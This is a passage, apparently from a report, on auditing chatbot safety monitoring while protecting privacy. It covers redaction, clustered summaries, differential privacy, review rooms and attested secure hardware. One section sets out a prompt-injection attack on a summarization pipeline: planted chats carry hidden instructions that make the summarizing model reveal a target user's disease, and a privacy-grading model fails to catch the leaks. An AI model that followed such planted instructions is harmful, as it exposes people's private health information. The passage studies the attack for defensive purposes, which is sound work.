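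A Florida arrest shows why both sides want better evidence. According to the arrest report, Claude's safety systems flagged a woman's alleged threats against a sheriff's office, and a person then reviewed them (Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026)). Anthropic had not confirmed the case. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that the woman faces a second-degree felony charge. She had reportedly treated Claude like a diary. The monitoring may have prevented violence if she meant the threats, but otherwise it turned private anger into a criminal case.

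Monitoring may also discourage people from seeking help. Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer users to the police. Suppose a pipeline leads to the right action for 65 of every 100 people in danger who confide in the chatbot. If 20 of the 100 stop confiding because of the monitoring, the pipeline helps only 52 of the remaining 80, and the other 20 also lose any good advice the chatbot would have given. Nobody seems to have measured how many people hold back, although the case for broad monitoring depends heavily on that number.

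Much of the disagreement is about what happens after software flags a conversation. If the software only shows the user a crisis line, no other person sees the conversation. Human review reveals it to a stranger, and a referral reveals it to the police. An operator can scan widely and still keep reviews and referrals rare. This would greatly reduce the number of people exposed, but it wouldn't satisfy everyone who objects to surveillance, because the scores that scanning produces are also sensitive records.

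### Removing identifying details

The simplest protection is to remove names and numbers before anyone reads a conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a Microsoft study of Bing Copilot conversations, describes automatic filters that removed phone numbers, email addresses, ZIP codes, and social security and credit card numbers before the researchers received the data. The researchers then ran classifiers on the text and analyzed files that contained only the classifiers' outputs and simple measurements. They published only figures that covered more than 200 users.

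Filters work well on details with a fixed format, such as card numbers, but a story can identify someone without containing any such details. Neighbors would know who wrote "I'm the only midwife on the island and I've started drinking at work," even though it contains no name.

Removing too much can ruin the evidence. If a user threatens a named classmate and the filter deletes the name, the reviewer can't tell whether the threat had a specific target. The publishers suing OpenAI complained of a similar problem with the chats OpenAI redacted. For an audit, consistent labels are better than blanks. The reviewer would see "PERSON 1, a classmate" wherever the name appeared, and could follow the threat without learning who the classmate is.

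### Summaries, clusters and an attack on them

Analysts can also study conversations without reading them. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that shows analysts only summaries of groups of similar conversations. A language model first writes a short answer to a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details. Software clusters similar answers and drops clusters with too few conversations or users. A larger model then writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining cluster, and another model grades how well the summary protects privacy.

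*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can state exactly how strong this protection is, because it depends on the models following their instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested the protection by attacking their own copy of the system.

Suppose the attacker knows a man's age and one of his symptoms, and the system drops clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker submits 49 chats that mention the same details, so that the software clusters them with the man's chat. The 49 chats also contain hidden instructions for the summarizing model to include the man's disease. His chat brings the cluster to 50, so the system keeps it, and the attacker reads the disease in the published summary.

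The results depended greatly on the models and the number of chats. The researchers mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. When the system used Claude models, the attacker confidently named the disease in 17% of cases and was always right. With Qwen models, it did so in 65% of cases and was right in 98% of them. With Claude models and 100,000 real chats, the rate fell to 2%, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Even at that rate, the breach is serious for the people affected. In a separate test, the grading model rejected none of the 163 summaries that revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top mark for privacy.

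Anthropic had the system audited when it let outside researchers use the system in 2026. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the published summaries, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). They identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

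Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. Anthropic judged planting conversations impractical because an outsider wouldn't know the study's question or dates, and the planted chats would have to be selected by random sampling. If a study samples 1 in 100 conversations, an attacker would need to plant about 5,000 to get 50 into it, and the target's chat would have only a 1% chance of being included, so an attack on a particular person is unlikely to work. But Anthropic treated outsiders who plant chats and researchers who design studies as separate risks, and a researcher who also planted chats would know much of what an outsider wouldn't. As with Facebook's privacy assessments, the company decided which risks the assessors should look for.

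Fixed categories leak less private information than free-text summaries. Annamalai and colleagues explain that OpenAI's system for studying usage removes identifying details, sorts chats into predefined categories, and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Because the system writes no summaries, a hidden instruction can't make it copy a user's disease into one, though an attacker could still use fake accounts to push a small group over the minimum. Predefined categories also can't show an auditor a kind of harm that nobody thought of.

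### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about one record. The program that produces the result adds random noise, so that the result would be nearly as likely without any particular conversation. Liu and colleagues give the standard definition. A program M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of results E,

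P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of a result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Smaller values give more privacy.

Suppose an operator wants to publish how many conversations in a small town last week were about suicide. The true number is 40, including one girl's conversation. A neighbor who already knows about the other 39 could work out from the exact figure that she had one. If the operator adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the published figure might be 42, which could easily have come from a true count of 39 or 40. If the neighbor initially thought there was a 50% chance that the girl had such a conversation, no published figure could raise that above 73%.

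| ε | 95% of the time, the noise is within | Highest the neighbor's 50% can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 75 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 73% |
| 25 | 0.1 | almost 100% |

The noise hardly matters for large totals. If the hypothetical service publishes its count of 61,925 flags with ε = 1, the figure will usually be off by three at most. But the same noise would make the most important count in the audit, the three or so misses among the unflagged conversations, unusable. The auditor therefore needs the exact count to estimate recall, and can add noise to what it publishes.

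Urania applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. It adds noise when it forms clusters and measures their size. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the program adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most frequent keywords, so a hidden instruction in a chat can't make it copy another user's words. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version with the very weak setting of ε = 25, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, depending on the models. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%.

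*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google used Urania to analyze 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images. The researchers did not look at any image or individual prompt, and they kept the total ε to at most 0.04. That is a strict privacy limit, but the researchers say the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used.

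Their guarantee also applies to each conversation separately. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that a user with several conversations can affect both the clusters and the statistics about them. For someone with 40 conversations in the data, an ε of 0.04 becomes 1.6, and the neighbor's 50% could rise to 83%. People in crisis may talk to a chatbot many times a day, so an audit of self-harm should protect all of a user's conversations together.

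Private methods for discovering categories also drop those with too few records, as Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) explain in *SHIP*. Their method uses a language model to suggest categories that would not be found from the data alone. An auditor can similarly fix the list of harms in advance, so that the operator has to report a noisy count for each one, even if it is close to zero.

An operator that advertises differential privacy should state its ε and δ, whether they cover a conversation or a user, and how many results it has released. Privacy losses add up across releases, so ten releases with ε = 1 each can together amount to ε = 10. Auditors can check such claims using *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency.

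### Review rooms and code that goes to the data

Some questions require a person to read the original conversations. In a secure review room, the auditor reads them on a computer with no internet access, printer or means of copying, and takes out only grades and notes that someone has checked for private details. California's new audit rules let operators impose similar limits. The auditor can still remember what they read, and the operator may be able to watch which cases the auditor opens. The contract should bar the operator's staff from seeing which cases were opened until the auditor has finished grading.

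The auditor can also send a program or a set of questions to the operator, which runs it on the conversations and returns only totals. In the pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations this way. Anthropic's staff checked the summaries before release and altered or removed fewer than 5% of them in each study, mainly to hide how users got around the company's safeguards.

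The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories without anyone noticing, because nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on a public dataset, but some that worked there failed on real Claude conversations. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. An auditor who asked "What danger is this user in?" could conclude that everyone was in danger. The question should allow an answer such as "none", and a person should check a small sample of the original conversations in a review room.

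The auditor also needs to know that the operator ran the program on all the data. Suppose the auditor plants 200 chats about an invented drug through ordinary accounts. If the program reports only 150, either it misclassified some of them or the operator left some out. If the operator adds noise to the totals, the auditor has to plant enough chats to distinguish a shortfall from the noise.

Google has built a system that requires less trust in the operator. A language model reads the data inside protected hardware and answers questions such as whether the user is frustrated, and only differentially private totals leave that hardware (Google Research, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the technology. Outsiders can inspect the code that handles the data, so they don't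 have to rely on Google's account of what it does.

### Chat services that a user's device can check

A trusted execution environment is a sealed, hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents even the company running the machine shouldn't be able to read. Some AI services process users' messages inside one and prove to the user's device which software is running there. This proof is called attestation.

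*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes how this works for a chat. The user's device and the sealed area first agree on a secret key. The hardware then proves that it is genuine and running in protected mode. In services that also attest their software, the chip signs a digital fingerprint of the code it has loaded, and the user's device checks it against a list of approved versions. If the fingerprint is on the list, the device encrypts the message so that only the sealed area can read it.

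Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. If the approved version sends a copy of every chat to the operator's safety team, the fingerprint will still match. Someone therefore has to read the code and confirm that it produces the approved fingerprint.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which can summarize a user's messages with AI, is one of the few such services with detailed public reviews. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine it before launch. The firm's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. Private Processing is designed to protect messages even from Meta's own engineers, so the reviewers looked for attacks by insiders as well as outsiders. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the flaws.

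| Flaw | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint | An insider could add code that copied messages, and the fingerprint would still match | Strict checks on those settings |
| The fingerprint left out tables that describe the computer's hardware | A fake device could read messages or keys from memory | A startup program that verifies the tables |
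| The system believed the firmware's own report of its security updates | Old, compromised firmware could pass as updated | A check against a certificate signed by the chipmaker |
| The proof contained nothing unique to the connection | Someone who broke in once could reuse the proof on a fake server | A proof tied to each connection |

In each case, the user's phone could have accepted the proof while the messages were exposed. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were low-severity or informational, and the public report includes its reasons. Trail of Bits delivered two more reports in April and May 2025 on whether the fixes worked. Parents will get much less information under California's rules.

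NCC Group (2025), a second firm, spent 115 person-days reviewing the service. It notes that two outside companies help protect users. Cloudflare keeps public logs of the approved software, and Fastly relays messages without revealing the senders to Meta. This would make it harder for Meta to target one user with altered software. But Trail of Bits found that outsiders still had difficulty rebuilding the software exactly, which they need to do to link the code they read to the fingerprint.

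Google commissioned similar reviews of Private AI Compute, which gives phones access to more powerful AI in the cloud, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). NCC Group says its coverage of some components was limited, including parts of the attestation, but considers it reasonable overall. Such reviews apply to the version the reviewers saw, so an auditor who returns a year later should compare the current fingerprint with the reviewed one and ask who has examined the changes.

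### Monitoring without a readable log

OpenAI's long-term plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages so that even the company can't read them, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. If it did this, its reviewers could no longer open a flagged chat, and auditors would lose their usual evidence.

Software inside the sealed area could still scan each message and show a crisis line, refuse a request or alert a linked parent without giving the operator the text. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* argues that AI can be private and still prevent misuse, but that the hardware may not be secure enough. Operators are already developing responses that need no human reader. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes plans for ChatGPT to answer more cautiously when recent chats show signs of possible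 violence, and to end chats that fixate on it.

Police referrals are harder because a person should read the conversation first. The sealed software could be set to release a chat to a reviewer only if its score exceeds a threshold, which users could check in the attested code. That threshold would have to be much higher than the hypothetical service's usual one, at which the software would release 61,925 chats a month, about 50,000 of them harmless. To make the threshold harder to evade, the operator could instead show it only to independent reviewers.

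An auditor could test such a system with planted chats and collect noisy totals of flags, warnings and releases. Measuring recall would be much harder because nobody could read a random sample of unflagged chats. A comparison with a second classifier inside the sealed area would probably overstate recall, and chats donated by users wouldn't be a typical sample.

It would also be impossible to review past cases. If OpenAI had kept no readable record of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, nobody could now examine whether its reviewers made a reasonable decision. California's law creates a further problem because it requires operators to keep some self-harm conversations and be able to export them. The sealed software could encrypt those conversations, with a key that opens them only when the law requires it. That seems a fair compromise, but users should know about this exception and auditors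 should test it.

### How to read a sample of real conversations

Most chatbots still keep readable logs, so auditors need rules for handling them. The following protocol combines parts of the Microsoft and Anthropic studies with precautions specific to conversations about harm.

The auditor and the operator first settle the legal basis for reading conversations. Under the GDPR, they must identify one of six grounds for using personal data, and they need a further justification for chats about sensitive subjects such as health. If only California law requires the audit, they can't rely on the "legal obligation" ground for a user in France, because that obligation has to come from EU or member-state law. Asking users for consent can solve the legal problem but skews the sample. The auditor may therefore need to sample each region separately, or leave one out and say so in the audit report.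 In every region, the operator should state in its privacy policy that outside auditors may read some conversations.

The auditor then writes down the question and the smallest sample that can answer it, and the operator prepares only the fields needed.

| Information | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|
| Account | A random code, with the key held by a separate team at the operator |
| Conversation | The full text, with consistent labels in place of names and addresses |
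| Age and place | An age group, and a country if it matters |
| Times | Hours since the first message, without dates |
| Score and earlier decisions | Nothing until the reviewer has recorded a grade |
| Photographs and files | A description first, and the original only if the grade depends on it |

Someone should check a few of the original conversations to make sure the labels haven't hidden evidence of harm. Reviewers who recognize a user stop reading and hand the case to a colleague.

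A log records who opened each conversation, when and for how long, and every search they ran. A person who doesn't grade conversations checks the log each week. If a reviewer had 500 conversations to grade and opened 512, that person asks the reviewer about the other 12. The auditor keeps a copy of the log so that the operator can't later change it.

The auditor also needs a plan for finding someone in danger. At the hypothetical service, a sample of 5,000 conversations from just below the threshold would contain about 122 harmful ones, so this will happen many times. The reviewer sends the random code to a clinician and a senior reviewer at the operator, who are on call whenever anyone is reading. The reviewer doesn't contact the user. The team with the key identifies the account, and the operator follows its normal crisis policy. The contract sets a deadline, perhaps 30 minutes for an immediate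 threat to life, and lets the auditor obtain the user's details and call the emergency services if the operator doesn't respond in time. The audit still counts the case as a miss because the operator's monitoring didn't find it.

An alert about an urgent case may come far too late if the sample is a year old, so the auditor should start with the newest conversations and have software check the whole sample for such cases on the first day.

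When the audit ends, the auditor keeps the grades, the random codes and a digital fingerprint of each conversation, and destroys any copies of the text. If the law requires the evidence to be kept longer, the operator keeps a sealed copy that neither the operator nor the auditor can open alone. The separate team destroys the key linking codes to accounts once no one needs it for a crisis case or a legal duty. To check that the auditor destroyed the text, someone outside the audit team can put a few invented conversations in the sample at the start, then search the auditor's laptops, email and backups for them after the deadline.
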